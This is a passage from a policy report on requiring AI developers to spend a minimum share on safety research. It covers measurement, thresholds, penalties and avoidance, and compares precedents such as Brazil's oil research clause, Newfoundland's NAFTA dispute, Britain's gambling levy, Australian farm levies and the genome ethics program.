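The main problem with enforcing a safety share is telling safety research from capability research. Better sensors for distinguishing training from inference would not solve it, because both kinds of research can involve training and inference. A safety researcher may train a model to behave deceptively in order to study it, and a capability researcher may use inference to write code. Fist and colleagues consider a rule that would allow one form of training only if its aim was to improve alignment, and note that compliance "may be impossible to verify in principle".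 Sensors are much better suited to checking the AI Futures Project's other requirement, that 70 percent of compute serve customers.

A regulator could make the safety share easier to measure by requiring companies to run qualifying research on designated machines. Inspectors could count these machines and confirm that they were busy, and auditors would then need to examine only the jobs run on them.

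The law could also put the burden of proof on the company. For their token tax, Irwin and colleagues propose that officials charge a standard rate when they can't verify a company's token count. Under a spending floor, the regulator could similarly treat undocumented compute as capability research. Poor records would then reduce the company's safety share, which would give the company a reason to keep good ones.

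### Thresholds and authority

A spending floor should exempt small companies, because the accounting might cost them more than the research. The FRONTIER Act bases a developer's duties on its size, and one of its sponsors says it targets a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary puts the bill's revenue thresholds at $50 million for ordinary developers and $5 billion for very large ones.

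Casper and colleagues would apply a law to any developer that exceeded either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. An early version of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, generally covered a model only if both training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost over $100 million, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either threshold. The bill closed DeepSeek's loophole by also covering models trained using a larger model that exceeded both thresholds. New York has since repealed and replaced that text, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

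A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a 10 percent floor applies to research budgets above $1 billion. A company that raises its budget from $999 million to $1.001 billion must then spend about $100 million on safety research. If the floor applied only to the part of the budget above $1 billion, the company would have to spend $100,000.

In the United States, Congress has the clearest authority to require a minimum share. The government used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to collect information from AI developers and later proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalized it, according to Fist and colleagues. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may take an act of Congress.

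Congress has been slow to act on AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Eleven AI bills cleared other committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A state could act sooner, and California is the obvious candidate because several frontier developers have their headquarters there. But a federal law could override the state's mandate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Any state mandate would be at risk until Congress decided how much authority to leave the states.

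### Penalties and surpluses

A fixed fine may cost less than the research a company avoids. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office. If a spending floor carried the same penalty and a shortfall counted as one continuing violation, the maximum fine would be $365 million a year. The developer in the example above would save $135 million by paying the maximum fine instead of making up its $500 million shortfall.

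The penalty for underspending should increase with the size of the shortfall and the chance that auditors will miss it. If auditors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than twice the missing amount, because at exactly twice, a company would break even on average. Honest mistakes deserve milder treatment. A company that reports its own shortfall could pay the missing amount, plus a modest surcharge, into a fund for independent research. Without the surcharge, companies could choose to pay into the fund instead of doing the required safety research, at no extra cost.

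Companies also need some flexibility between years. If the base were averaged over two years, the developer in the earlier example, which trains a large model only every second year, would owe a steady $2.67 billion a year instead of alternating between $3.33 billion and $2 billion. The law could also let companies carry a surplus forward, so a company that spends $1.2 billion when it owes $1 billion would owe $200 million less the next year.

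Letting companies postpone a shortfall would be riskier, especially if the requirement is a share of compute. Suppose a company falls short by 2 percent of its compute, and its compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. A year later, it could supply the missing chip-hours with only half a percent of its compute. OpenAI's pledge lost most of its value in the same way. The law should require a company to make up a missed percentage with the same percentage of its later, larger total.

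### Moving work abroad or into other companies

If the required share applied only to research done in the United States, a developer could move its capability research to a data center abroad and keep its safety team in the country. Its safety share would rise because the American spending it is measured against would shrink. Congress could prevent this by counting the worldwide spending of any corporate group that sells AI to Americans. The FRONTIER Act's definition of development spending already includes money paid in foreign commerce. Auditors would still need access to foreign sites, which another government might refuse.

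A network of trusted servers could help locate the chips by estimating each chip's position from how quickly it answers a signal. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years, and expects a software version to be practical soon. The network would not reveal what the chips were doing.

A developer could also move research into a separate company and buy the finished models. Casper and colleagues' rules would cover much of this, because they count purchases and treat formal partners as one developer. But a developer that paid a friendly supplier $50 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train would keep $950 million out of its base. For deals between companies with common owners or long-term contracts, the regulator could count the supplier's costs instead of the price.

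Moving the whole company abroad would be a much larger step, and it would not help a developer that still wanted American customers if the law covered everyone who sold to them. Foreign investors might instead challenge the mandate under a trade agreement, as oil companies did over a research spending requirement in Canada.

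## Industries where companies must spend a set share on research

AI developers have no legal duty to spend a set share on safety research, but companies in some other industries must spend a share of their revenue on research. Brazil has imposed such a rule on oil companies since 1998. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador has a smaller scheme, which led to two international legal disputes. Both governments mainly wanted to develop local industry, so their experience is better evidence of how companies and regulators behave under such a rule than of how much it can improve safety.

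### Brazil's 1 percent rule for oil companies

The Brazilian state has a monopoly over the country's oil and gas, which companies extract under contract. Most of these contracts require research spending only for large or very profitable fields. Mayer Brown's *Research, Development and Innovation in the O&G Industry* (2022) explains that a company with an ordinary concession must spend 1 percent of a field's gross revenue on research if it also owes the government an extra charge for the field's high output or profits. Under contracts that share production with the state, the same rate applies once a field's output is high enough. One special contract from 2010 has a rate of 0.5 percent.

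Companies owed about R$2 million in research spending in 1998 and R$4.2 billion (nearly $800 million) in 2024, according to *Relatório Anual de Tecnologia e Meio Ambiente 2024*, the annual report of the oil regulator ANP (Fonseca, Lima and colleagues, 2024). The total since 1998 is R$34.4 billion, of which the state-controlled company Petrobras owed 79 percent. The amount varies widely from year to year. It fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2016, then almost tripled between 2020 and 2022. Obligations on individual fields can also stop and resume, as they did for the Marlim field in late 2024 after nine quarters without any.

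The contracts also limit who may do the research, and ANP (2025) lists the required shares.

| Type of contract | Universities and research institutes | Brazilian companies | Company's free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, bidding rounds 0–10 | At least 50% | No minimum | The rest |
| Concessions, rounds 11–13, and the first production-sharing contract | At least 50% | At least 10% | The rest |
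| Later concessions and production-sharing contracts | 30–40% | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| Special contract of 2010 | 100% | None | None |

Oil companies can spend the share in the last column on their own laboratories. This is up to half of the required research money under the oldest contracts and up to 40 percent under the newest.

### How the regulator decides what counts

ANP (2023) set out the current rules in a resolution issued in March 2023. Qualifying research ranges from basic science to building prototypes and pilot plants, and a company must do it in Brazil unless it can show that a particular service is unavailable there. The resolution lists many topics, but most themes end with the entry "other", so the list excludes very little. A more useful model is the exclusion of environmental research that merely meets the demands of environmental regulators without contributing something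 new to science or technology. A rule for AI could exclude legally required safety tests in the same way.

Companies can start ordinary research projects without permission. They send ANP a work plan within 90 days of starting, and a technical and financial report within 120 days of finishing. ANP then decides whether the work was research and whether each expense was justified. Companies need advance approval only for seven kinds of project that are not quite research, such as improving a laboratory, training suppliers or paying for scholarships. ANP has 45 days to decide on these. A company that is unsure whether a project qualifies can ask for a ruling, which takes up to 60 days.

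Several accounting rules are meant to prevent padded budgets. A company can count a researcher's pay only for hours spent on the project, and only up to the legal ceiling on civil servants' pay. It cannot count profit or unspecified costs. ANP can visit a laboratory with 15 days' notice or order an independent audit, but the oil company chooses and hires the auditor and may count the fee towards its research obligation.

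The penalty for spending too little is mild. Companies have 18 months to spend each year's money. Under most contracts, any shortfall or spending that ANP rejects is added to the next year's obligation, with interest at Brazil's benchmark rate. Only the special contract of 2010 has a surcharge, which requires the company to pay the treasury the missing amount plus 30 percent, unless it was not to blame. A company that spends more than required can carry the surplus forward, also with interest.

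ANP has rewritten its rules several times, with major versions in 2005, 2015 and 2023. It has persistently aimed to bring in more Brazilian suppliers and to keep up with the industry. According to Fonseca and colleagues, changes to both the contracts and the regulations have widened what the suppliers can do with the money. A 2022 amendment clarified that renewable energy qualifies, and ApexBrasil, the country's trade promotion agency, reports that the amendment expanded the eligible activities. The 2023 version mainly combined the 2015 regulation and its later amendments into one text.

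### What the Brazilian money has bought

In 2024 companies submitted plans for 758 projects, worth R$14 billion over their lifetimes. One prototype accounts for R$6 billion of that. It will test HISEP, a system patented by Petrobras that works on the seabed, separating gas rich in carbon dioxide from oil and pumping the gas back underground. Five oil companies are paying for the prototype, and FMC Technologies do Brasil will build it.

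Because of that project, Brazilian companies appear to receive almost half of the planned money. Without it, they would receive about 10 percent, universities and institutes 46 percent, and the oil companies themselves 45 percent. The rules count a company as Brazilian if it is set up under Brazilian law and run from Brazil, so the largest recipients include local subsidiaries of the foreign oil-service firms Halliburton and Schlumberger. An AI law that reserved money for "independent" researchers would need a stricter definition, or a developer might set up a nominally independent institute of its own.

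IBP's *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024), a briefing from the industry's trade association, credits the clause with a supercomputing center, support for a particle accelerator and the training of thousands of specialists. It also expects HISEP to raise output and cut costs and emissions. The laboratories exist, and many are at universities that could hardly have paid for them alone. But the briefing does not estimate what the companies would have spent without the clause. This omission matters most for Petrobras, which plans to do about half of its 2024 projects (by value) itself and would have had good commercial reasons to develop something like HISEP anyway.

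Nobody appears to have measured well how much of this research companies would have funded without the requirement. Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa note in *A Cláusula Compulsória de PD&I da ANP como Instrumento Estratégico* that few studies have systematically assessed the clause's effects. Their own study was still in progress when they wrote, and its early results cover growth in spending and how well the projects fit sustainability goals.

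The official audits are more critical. An internal audit in 2016 found ANP's supervision unsatisfactory and recommended that it develop objective measures of results. A second audit, completed in 2023, found that ANP had not carried out the recommendations and that the situation had worsened, partly because the agency had no adequate computer system. Its staff had a large backlog and often examined projects long after the work was done. They concentrated on the accounts and did not analyze what the research had achieved.

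Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, added that the program had no clear medium- or long-term goals and that the way ANP inspected projects discouraged innovation. A company that risks having its spending rejected years later will prefer safe projects that are easy to document. ANP accepts much of this criticism. In 2024 it tested two new kinds of audit, one of management and one of technology, and in July 2025 it began consulting on another rewrite of the rules that would judge projects more by their results.

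ANP's record suggests that a minimum spending requirement for AI could be hard to administer, even if it covered few companies. Only twelve companies owed money in 2024, about as many as a law on frontier developers might cover, and ANP still could not keep up. An AI regulator could have even more work, because the workload depends on the number of projects, and an AI developer may start more experiments in a week than Brazil's oil industry starts in a year.

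### Brazil's electricity companies

Brazil's electricity companies have had a similar duty since 2000, supervised by another regulator, ANEEL. The basic rate is 1 percent of net operating revenue, although distributors divide theirs between research and energy efficiency. Companies spend only part of the research money on projects they run themselves and pay the rest to a national science fund and the energy ministry, so the scheme is partly a spending floor and partly a levy.

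A 2021 law diverted unspent balances and part of the new money from research to holding down electricity bills. Politicians can be tempted to take unspent research money, and a company that is slow to start good projects gives them a reason to do so.

The government has also tried to steer both schemes. In a 2021 resolution, its energy council asked ANEEL and ANP to prioritize seven subjects, including hydrogen, nuclear energy, biofuels, energy storage and digital technology. These subjects made up R$1.9 billion of the R$14 billion that oil companies planned in 2024, which was about twice the 2023 figure but only 14 percent of the total. More than half of the R$1.9 billion went to digital technology, which oil companies had plenty of reasons to want. If an AI law merely encouraged work on neglected safety problems, developers might likewise choose the priority that was most useful to their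 products.

### The Newfoundland guidelines and the NAFTA case

In November 2004, Newfoundland's offshore petroleum board adopted guidelines that required offshore oil companies to spend a percentage of their revenue on research, education and training in the province. Companies already had to support local research and training under benefits plans approved by the board, but no rule specified how much. The guidelines applied retroactively from April 2004, and companies had to follow them to get permission to produce oil. Companies could do the work themselves, pay others to do it, or put the money into a fund run by the board.

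The operators lost a challenge in the provincial courts. In 2007 two American investors, Mobil Investments and Murphy Oil, took Canada to arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), claiming about C$66 million. The Government of Canada's *NAFTA* summary of the case describes two complaints.

The investors' first claim was that Canada had treated them unfairly by changing the rules after they had invested. The tribunal rejected this claim in 2012. It found no evidence that officials had clearly promised never to introduce such guidelines, and it held that the treaty protected investors only from egregious behavior.

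The companies won on the second complaint. NAFTA prohibited governments from requiring investors to buy or favor local goods or services. Canada argued that research was not a "service", and that companies could comply by doing the research in-house without buying anything. The tribunal rejected both arguments and found that the guidelines would, in practice, require local spending.

As a fallback, Canada also relied on an exemption it had made when it signed NAFTA, which covered the laws under which the board operated and later measures made under those laws. The tribunal decided by two votes to one that the exemption did not cover the guidelines, because they were inconsistent with the benefits plans the board had already approved. The third arbitrator, Philippe Sands, found no breach. ABLawg's *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013), a commentary from the University of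 Calgary's law faculty, calls the majority's reading of the exemption "absurdly narrow".

In 2015 the tribunal awarded Mobil C$13.9 million and Murphy C$3.4 million, plus interest, for the years 2004 to 2012. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost, and paid in April 2016.

The guidelines stayed in force, so Mobil brought a second case over its later spending. *Mobil v. Canada (II)*, a case summary by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, dates that spending to 2012–2015. Mobil later extended its claim to cover the remaining life of the two oil projects, which could last until 2047. The parties settled in February 2020, according to the Government of Canada.

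An AI mandate could face a similar legal challenge, but the risk is fairly easy to avoid. The companies won because Canada wanted the research done in one province. Foreign investors would have a much weaker claim against a law that let developers do safety research anywhere. A law that reserved the money for domestic universities could face the same claim. NAFTA's successor also gives investors fewer opportunities to sue, but other trade agreements contain similar prohibitions, so a legislature should check them before adding a local requirement.

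### Separating extra research from ordinary research

The argument about damages is the part of the Newfoundland case most useful for AI. The companies could recover only the cost of research they would not have done without the guidelines, so the tribunal had to measure how much of the spending on each project was additional, which regulators rarely do. *Award* (2015), published by ICSID, the World Bank body that administers such disputes, explains how the tribunal did this for sixteen disputed items.

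To win compensation, the companies had to show that the research was extra. Canada, which had defended the guidelines, tried to show that much of it was ordinary business. Under a spending floor with an additionality rule, each side would have the opposite incentive.

Canada argued that any research that met a project's needs was ordinary, including work to increase production or improve safety. The companies replied that they had to spend the money anyway and had tried to make it useful. Their witness described looking for work "of some benefit to the project, even if it is unnecessary". The companies also argued that even a careful company limits its spending on safety, just as car makers do not fit every new safety feature regardless of cost.

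The tribunal's majority did not fully accept either side's test. It reasoned that a project could be useful and still not be ordinary, because a sensible company would choose useful projects to meet a spending requirement. Nor did an earlier start prove that a project was ordinary, because the company might have expanded it to meet the new requirement. The majority looked for practical signs of whether the work was extra. It accepted one item partly because competitors could use the results, which was not how the companies normally did research. It rejected another because the companies had described it in their own documents as the second phase of work they began before increasing their spending to comply. It rejected a third because it could not separate the study from a broader one that the companies admitted was ordinary.

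Even with witnesses, internal documents and a hearing on damages, the arbitrators found the work difficult. They blamed the lack of a clear baseline of spending before the guidelines, and noted that there would have been less uncertainty if the companies had paid into the board's fund. An AI regulator would face the same problem with thousands of projects. The easiest remedy is to make developers report their safety spending for a year or two before any minimum takes effect. The sign that helped the tribunal most was a company sharing its results with competitors, but this would be less useful under a rule that made every company publish.

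The case also shows that the guidelines changed behavior slowly. The companies' witness testified that neither oil project had spent anything extra between 2004 and 2008, the first four years of the guidelines. They began to comply seriously only around 2010. Meanwhile they built up a shortfall, which they partly covered with letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the company does not). Four years is a long delay in the oil industry, and it could be longer than the whole period in which safety research matters most for AI.

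Taxpayers also paid for some of the research. The companies claimed a Canadian tax credit worth 32 percent of eligible research spending, and the tribunal subtracted it from their compensation. With the credit, C$100 million of extra eligible research costs a company C$68 million. A country with a research tax credit should decide in advance whether spending under a mandate qualifies for it.

### Indian companies that already spent more than the minimum

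A minimum can also reduce spending by companies that were already above it. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires large companies to spend 2 percent of their average profits on social purposes such as education and health. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies that had spent less than 2 percent increased their spending after the rule took effect, while large companies that had spent more than 2 percent cut theirs.

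Suppose two AI developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. One spends 2 percent of it on safety and the other 8 percent. A 5 percent floor makes the first spend another $300 million on safety, but if the second cuts its share to the minimum, it spends $300 million less and the total stays the same. The second developer would also have more money to compete with the first.

AI developers might not behave like Indian companies, whose social spending rarely improves their products. A developer would probably cut only its long-run safety work. A legislature could forbid each company from spending a smaller share on safety research than it did in the past. The past share should be based on years before anyone proposed the law, since otherwise a company could lower its obligation by cutting safety research early.

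### What carries over to AI

Brazil's choice of revenue as the base is worth copying, for the same reasons that favor it for a levy. Its weakness for a spending floor is that revenue may have little to do with how much research a company does. At Brazil's 1 percent rate, a developer with revenue of $20 billion and a research budget of $8 billion would have to spend $200 million, only 2.5 percent of its research budget. The rate on revenue would have to be 4 percent to require a tenth of the research budget.

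Requiring companies to spend a set share on outside researchers would also work for AI, but Brazil had time to build up its institutions. Companies there did not owe R$1 billion a year until 2011, thirteen years after the clause began, and ANP has now accredited 1,112 research units at 207 institutions. Far fewer groups are ready to do AI safety research on that scale, so the share reserved for outsiders could start low and rise every year.

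ANP's rule on secrecy is a compromise that AI policymakers could adapt. Companies may patent their research results but may not keep them as trade secrets. ANP publishes each project's title, aim, cost and participants, but keeps the technical details confidential for five years, or ten if a company needs longer to bring the technology to market. Five years would be far too long for AI, where a safety method may be obsolete within one. But publishing basic facts about every project immediately would reveal few secrets and would let outsiders notice if a developer spent its whole quota on making chatbots cheaper.

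Brazil's limit on pay would need more adjustment. Some limit is sensible, because a developer could otherwise fill its quota by giving a few safety researchers very large stock awards. But leading AI researchers earn many times what a senior civil servant does, so a limit at the Brazilian level would exclude much of the cost of good research.

Governments also have less bargaining power over AI developers than Brazil has over oil companies. Brazil controls the oil, which cannot move abroad, and companies accept the research clause in exchange for the right to extract it. IBP argues that the clause also binds the government, which cannot change it in contracts it has already signed. Governments could put a similar clause in contracts to buy AI services, but a developer could turn down those contracts and keep its private customers. A spending minimum for the whole industry would need a law,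 which a later legislature could repeal.

The largest difference between Brazil's oil mandate and an AI safety mandate is the purpose of the research. Brazil wants its oil industry to become more productive, so a project that makes oil cheaper to extract is a success even if it mainly benefits the company that paid for it. Because the companies' interests and the government's largely coincide, the regulator, ANP, can define research loosely. The equivalent in AI would be a project that makes models more capable. A safety spending floor is not supposed to fund such projects, and Brazil's rules were not designed to exclude them.

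## Levies and reserved budgets that paid for research in other fields

Brazil's oil companies choose many of their own research projects, and the results usually help their business. A company has much less reason to want research into the harm its products cause. Britain has funded research into gambling harm since April 2025 through a compulsory levy on gambling companies. A public agency awards most of the research money, and the companies that pay have no vote on the grants.

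The gambling levy is therefore a useful precedent for a levy on AI developers, but it is too new to have produced much research. Australia's levies on farm produce and the American program on the ethics of genome research have run for decades. However, the farmers mostly pay for research that helps them, and the genome program spends taxpayers' money.

### Gambling companies' donations before the levy

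Under the old system, Great Britain's Gambling Commission required every company it licensed to make an annual donation toward work on gambling harm. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) explains that the Commission had no power to set the amount. Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* puts the industry's usual donation at 0.1 percent of profits. The four largest companies had publicly promised 1 percent of their gross gambling yield (the money customers stake minus the winnings paid out), and they provided the vast majority of the donations. A smaller competitor could meet the same license condition by donating far less.

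Most of the money went to one charity, GambleAware. In the 2022/23 financial year, it received about £47 million from gambling companies and spent about £9 million on research. Britain's public research councils awarded only about £3 million for gambling research between 2019 and late 2024, so researchers had few other places to apply. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, found it hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received GambleAware money, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025).

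Many of these researchers themselves distrusted the system. Wardle, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *Open letter from UK based academic scientists to the secretaries of state*, objected to continuing support for voluntary funding. Will Prochaska, who directs a campaign against gambling advertising, told Times Higher Education that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of why certain people become addicted, but was less keen on studies of whether its products and advertising were to blame. If he is right, donors could bias a whole field by choosing which questions to fund, even if every study was honest.

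The UK government wrote of a "perception" that the gambling industry had too much influence, which damaged trust and the quality of research. It did not say that companies had interfered with particular studies. The perception also kept people out of the field. McAlaney said he had colleagues, very good behavioral psychologists, who would never work on gambling research because of the risk to their reputations. The government pointed to academics' lack of interest in a low-status subject as a barrier, and did not regard a shortage of research council money as the main one.

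### How Britain set the rates

In the Gambling Act 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it for twenty years. A law that merely permits an AI levy could go unused for just as long.

The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates that companies now pay on the previous year's gross gambling yield.

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
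| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centers and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gambling machine suppliers | 0.1% |

Online companies pay the highest rate because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling, and because casinos and betting shops cost more to run. New Zealand ties its rates to harm more directly, with a formula that includes how many people seek help for problems with each kind of gambling. An AI levy could also charge more for more dangerous models, but it could not base those rates on the number of victims of a catastrophe that has not happened.

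British ministers chose how much the gambling levy should raise before they set its rates. They wanted £90–100 million a year, a figure based on what comparable services cost in other areas of health. They admitted that they could not calculate the full cost of gambling harm to society, or predict with any precision how much a given project would reduce it. When the Gambling Commission found that the proposed rates would raise only about £84 million, ministers increased them slightly. The levy then raised just under £120 million in its first year, almost a fifth more than the top of the forecast. Online companies paid about 83 percent of it, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament (*Gambling*, 2025).

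The levy is simple to collect. Gambling companies already report their yield to the Gambling Commission, and using the previous year's figure avoids forecasts and refunds. Companies must pay the levy to keep their licenses, according to Amusement Network's *Concern Over Statutory RET Levy*. AI developers do not need a license to operate, so a legislature would have to find another penalty for those that refused to pay.

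Ministers dropped two parts of their original plan. They had meant to exempt any license holder with a yield below £500,000, but found that this would excuse about 80 percent of license holders. The final rules exempt only companies that would owe £10 or less. Ministers had also planned to charge the four largest companies 1 percent immediately, while phasing in the full rates for the rest over three years. The four complained that this would penalize them for having volunteered to give more. AI developers with large safety budgets could make the same complaint about a rule that forbade each company from spending a smaller share on safety than it had in the past.

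### Who awards the research money

The government gives half of the levy to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. It had originally proposed between 10 and 20 percent for research, and it justified the final figure as in line with spending in other areas. GambleAware's research spending had equalled about 19 percent of its donations, so research kept roughly the same share of a larger total.

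Research received £22.1 million in 2025–26, according to *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national agency that oversees the research councils. UKRI describes this as 20 percent of the levy, but 20 percent of £120 million would be £24 million, and UKRI does not explain the difference. After subtracting the £9 million from GambleAware, which was due to close by March 2026, the field gained about £13 million a year.

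UKRI awards most of the research money, and a small part goes to the Gambling Commission for questions relevant to its work as a regulator. Officials from several departments and from the Scottish and Welsh governments sit on a board that monitors the whole levy. This arrangement keeps the companies and the regulator away from most grant decisions. It also gives the field a steadier income than the settlements with rule-breaking companies, which the Gambling Commission had sometimes directed to research. The government found that research funded through such settlements and through GambleAware lacked consistent aims.

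Some campaigners distrust the culture department, which oversees the gambling levy. *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article in LabourList, complains that the department cares more about the health of gambling companies than about the health of their customers, and that prevention grants are awarded as opaquely as under the old system. An AI levy would invite similar suspicion if a department that also promotes the AI industry oversaw it.

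### The dispute over industry partners

The levy was meant to end the industry's influence over research, but UKRI's first large call for proposals revived the dispute over that influence. In June 2025, UKRI invited bids for a £10 million center to coordinate gambling research. Applicants had to form partnerships outside universities, and UKRI listed "industry" among the possible partners. In a companion call for smaller research partnerships, it described project co-leaders from industry as "eligible and encouraged".

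Researchers told the *British Medical Journal* that these policies "will not protect the research process" from industry influence, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have* (2025). Prochaska said the gambling industry could have written the original conflict-of-interest policy and research themes. The minister answered that the oversight board would deal with the problem, as reported in Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*.

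UKRI revised the call seven times in less than two months. It explained that "industry" meant any kind of business and that nobody had to work with gambling companies. In the amended version, UKRI still calls outside partnerships essential, but refuses to fund companies that pay the levy. It also forbids researchers to work with industries whose core business can harm public health. The only exception is contact with such a company for a limited time and purpose, for example to obtain data that only the company holds. Researchers must get approval in advance and disclose the contact, and the company may not fund the work directly or be a co-author.

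The rules later became stricter. UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*, a call for projects that will start in 2027, lists gambling among the excluded industries and bans all co-funding by license holders, but keeps the exception for data.

Some academics wanted to go further and exclude anyone who had taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies in the previous three years. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said that a five-year gap was generally good practice in such fields. McAlaney objected that a ban would shut out nearly every established gambling researcher. UKRI chose a milder rule. It expects researchers not to hold money from the levy and from a gambling company at the same time.

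The blog post *The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025) accuses UKRI of changing its terms under pressure from anti-gambling academics and campaigners, and complains that people who had never written about gambling were suddenly interested in it. The government had hoped for new researchers, because a small number of academics had produced most of the British studies. But the criticism about pressure is reasonable, because an agency that rewrites a call seven times after complaints is open to influence from whoever complains most effectively, even when the changes are improvements.

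To allow research on unreleased models, an AI levy would need an exception like UKRI's, which lets researchers use a company's data without the company funding the study or being named on it. The exception does not oblige companies to cooperate. UKRI plans only to encourage them to share data, and applicants who have arranged access must include a letter of support from whoever controls the data. A gambling company can therefore block a study of its customers by withholding its records.

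Excluding researchers because of past industry funding would probably do more damage in AI safety than in gambling research. Many of the people best able to study frontier models have worked for a developer, and a fund that excluded them for five years would lose much of the expertise it was meant to pay for.

### What the gambling money has paid for

UKRI's program has a budget of about £20–25 million a year until 2030. As of August 2026, its web page listed a national research center led by the University of Glasgow, 19 partnerships between universities and other organizations, and several researchers placed in government departments. UKRI has also paid for 32 quick reviews of existing evidence, on subjects including limits on advertising, betting with cryptocurrency, and the effects of poor sleep.

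Most of this is preparation for new research. UKRI expects to award its larger project grants, worth up to £2 million each, in April 2027, and the projects must start by October 2027. That deadline is two and a half years after the levy began, even though Britain already had an agency with staff and procedures for awarding grants. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A government could shorten the delay by agreeing conflict-of-interest rules and inviting proposals before the first payments arrive.

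Nobody can yet tell whether the research will reduce harm. The culture department has promised a yearly report on the levy's finances and progress. Murray (2026) said in *Gambling* in March that he expected the first one in the summer, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The government has also promised a formal review by 2030, which will cover how the money is split between research, prevention and treatment.

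### Australia's farm levies

Australian farmers have paid compulsory research levies for decades, often because their industry bodies asked for them. A farm that paid to breed a new variety of wheat would also benefit neighbors who had not contributed, just as an AI developer that publishes a safety method benefits other developers.

The present system dates from 1989. The government collects the levies and passes the money to fifteen research and development corporations, most of which serve one industry, such as grain or cotton. Grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of most crops they sell. Cattle producers pay $5 a head, though most of that goes to marketing. The government matches each dollar a corporation spends on eligible research, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output.

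Some of the corporations are public bodies whose boards the agriculture minister appoints, and others are industry-owned companies. Most of them commission research from universities, government laboratories and private firms. Farmers have considerable influence over the research priorities and, in some industries, over the levy rate. Wool growers vote on their rate every three years, and in 2018 they cut it from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

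The corporations regularly assess their own results. A 2010 round of studies found about $10 in benefits over 25 years for each dollar spent. Even if that estimate is right, it does not measure how much of the research depended on public money. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, concluded that farmers would have had good reason to pay for much of it without such a large subsidy. It recommended halving the limit on matching payments and creating a separate body for rural research with wider public benefits. The government left the limit unchanged.

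The Australian system works fairly well in giving a large say to the people who pay, because they want the research to succeed. AI developers with the same influence over a fund would have reason to vote for a low rate and to favor work that made their products more reliable. The Productivity Commission's criticism also applies to matching developers' contributions with public money. Matching is most useful for research that developers would not choose to fund.

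### A reserved share for the ethics of genome research

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, set aside part of its American budget to study the project's consequences. In 1988 James Watson, the new head of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that some of the money would go to ethical and social questions. The share began at about 3 percent and rose to 5 percent, which Congress made the legal minimum for NIH's genome center in 1993. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, reserved about 3 percent of its genome budget.

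Nobody appears to have derived these percentages from an estimate of how much research was needed. Still, 3 to 5 percent of a project that planners expected to cost $3 billion comes to $90–150 million, a very large sum for bioethics. Because the share was fixed, the ethics budget grew with the scientific one, and its supporters did not have to argue for it again every year.

The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) program funded hundreds of studies on subjects such as privacy, consent and genetic testing. Many researchers built careers on its grants, which helped create a profession. In 1997 a task force it sponsored recommended closer federal oversight of genetic tests, and the government set up an advisory committee in response.

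Critics complained that the ELSI program had little influence on policy. In 1992, a House committee argued that the program had no effective way to turn research into government decisions, and called for an independent body to do so. The best-known law on the subject, which forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate based on genetic information, passed in 2008, thirteen years after members of Congress began introducing such bills. ELSI research informed that debate, but it is hard to show that the law would have passed later without the research. Some critics also doubted that a program inside the agency running the project would ever question the project.

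A reserved share for AI safety could fail in the same way, by paying for good studies that no developer or regulator has to act on. The risk is smaller for technical work, because a developer can adopt a better monitoring method without waiting for Congress. It is greater for findings that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release. A law could require the regulator to publish a response to such findings within a few months.

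### The three schemes compared

| | Britain's gambling levy | Australia's farm levies | American genome ethics program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.1–1.1% of gross gambling yield, with a fifth for research | Varies by product; about 1% of sales for most grains, plus public matching | About 3%, later at least 5%, of NIH's genome research budget |
| Control | Mostly UKRI, with a board of officials monitoring the levy | Research corporations, with strong influence from farmers | The agencies that funded the genome project |
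| Independence | High from companies, which can still withhold data | Low from farmers, by design | Grants to outside researchers, but from the agencies whose project they studied |
| Evidence of results | Too early to judge | High estimated returns, but doubts about what public money added | Many studies and a new profession, but limited influence on policy |

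## How large the share should be and who would bear the cost

Neither the American genome program's 5 percent nor the one-third proposed for AI appears to be based on an estimate of how much research was needed. Two economic models come closer. Jones asks how much a country should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Gan asks whether the compute for extra safety research should be taken from customers or from capability research.

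### What a lower risk is worth

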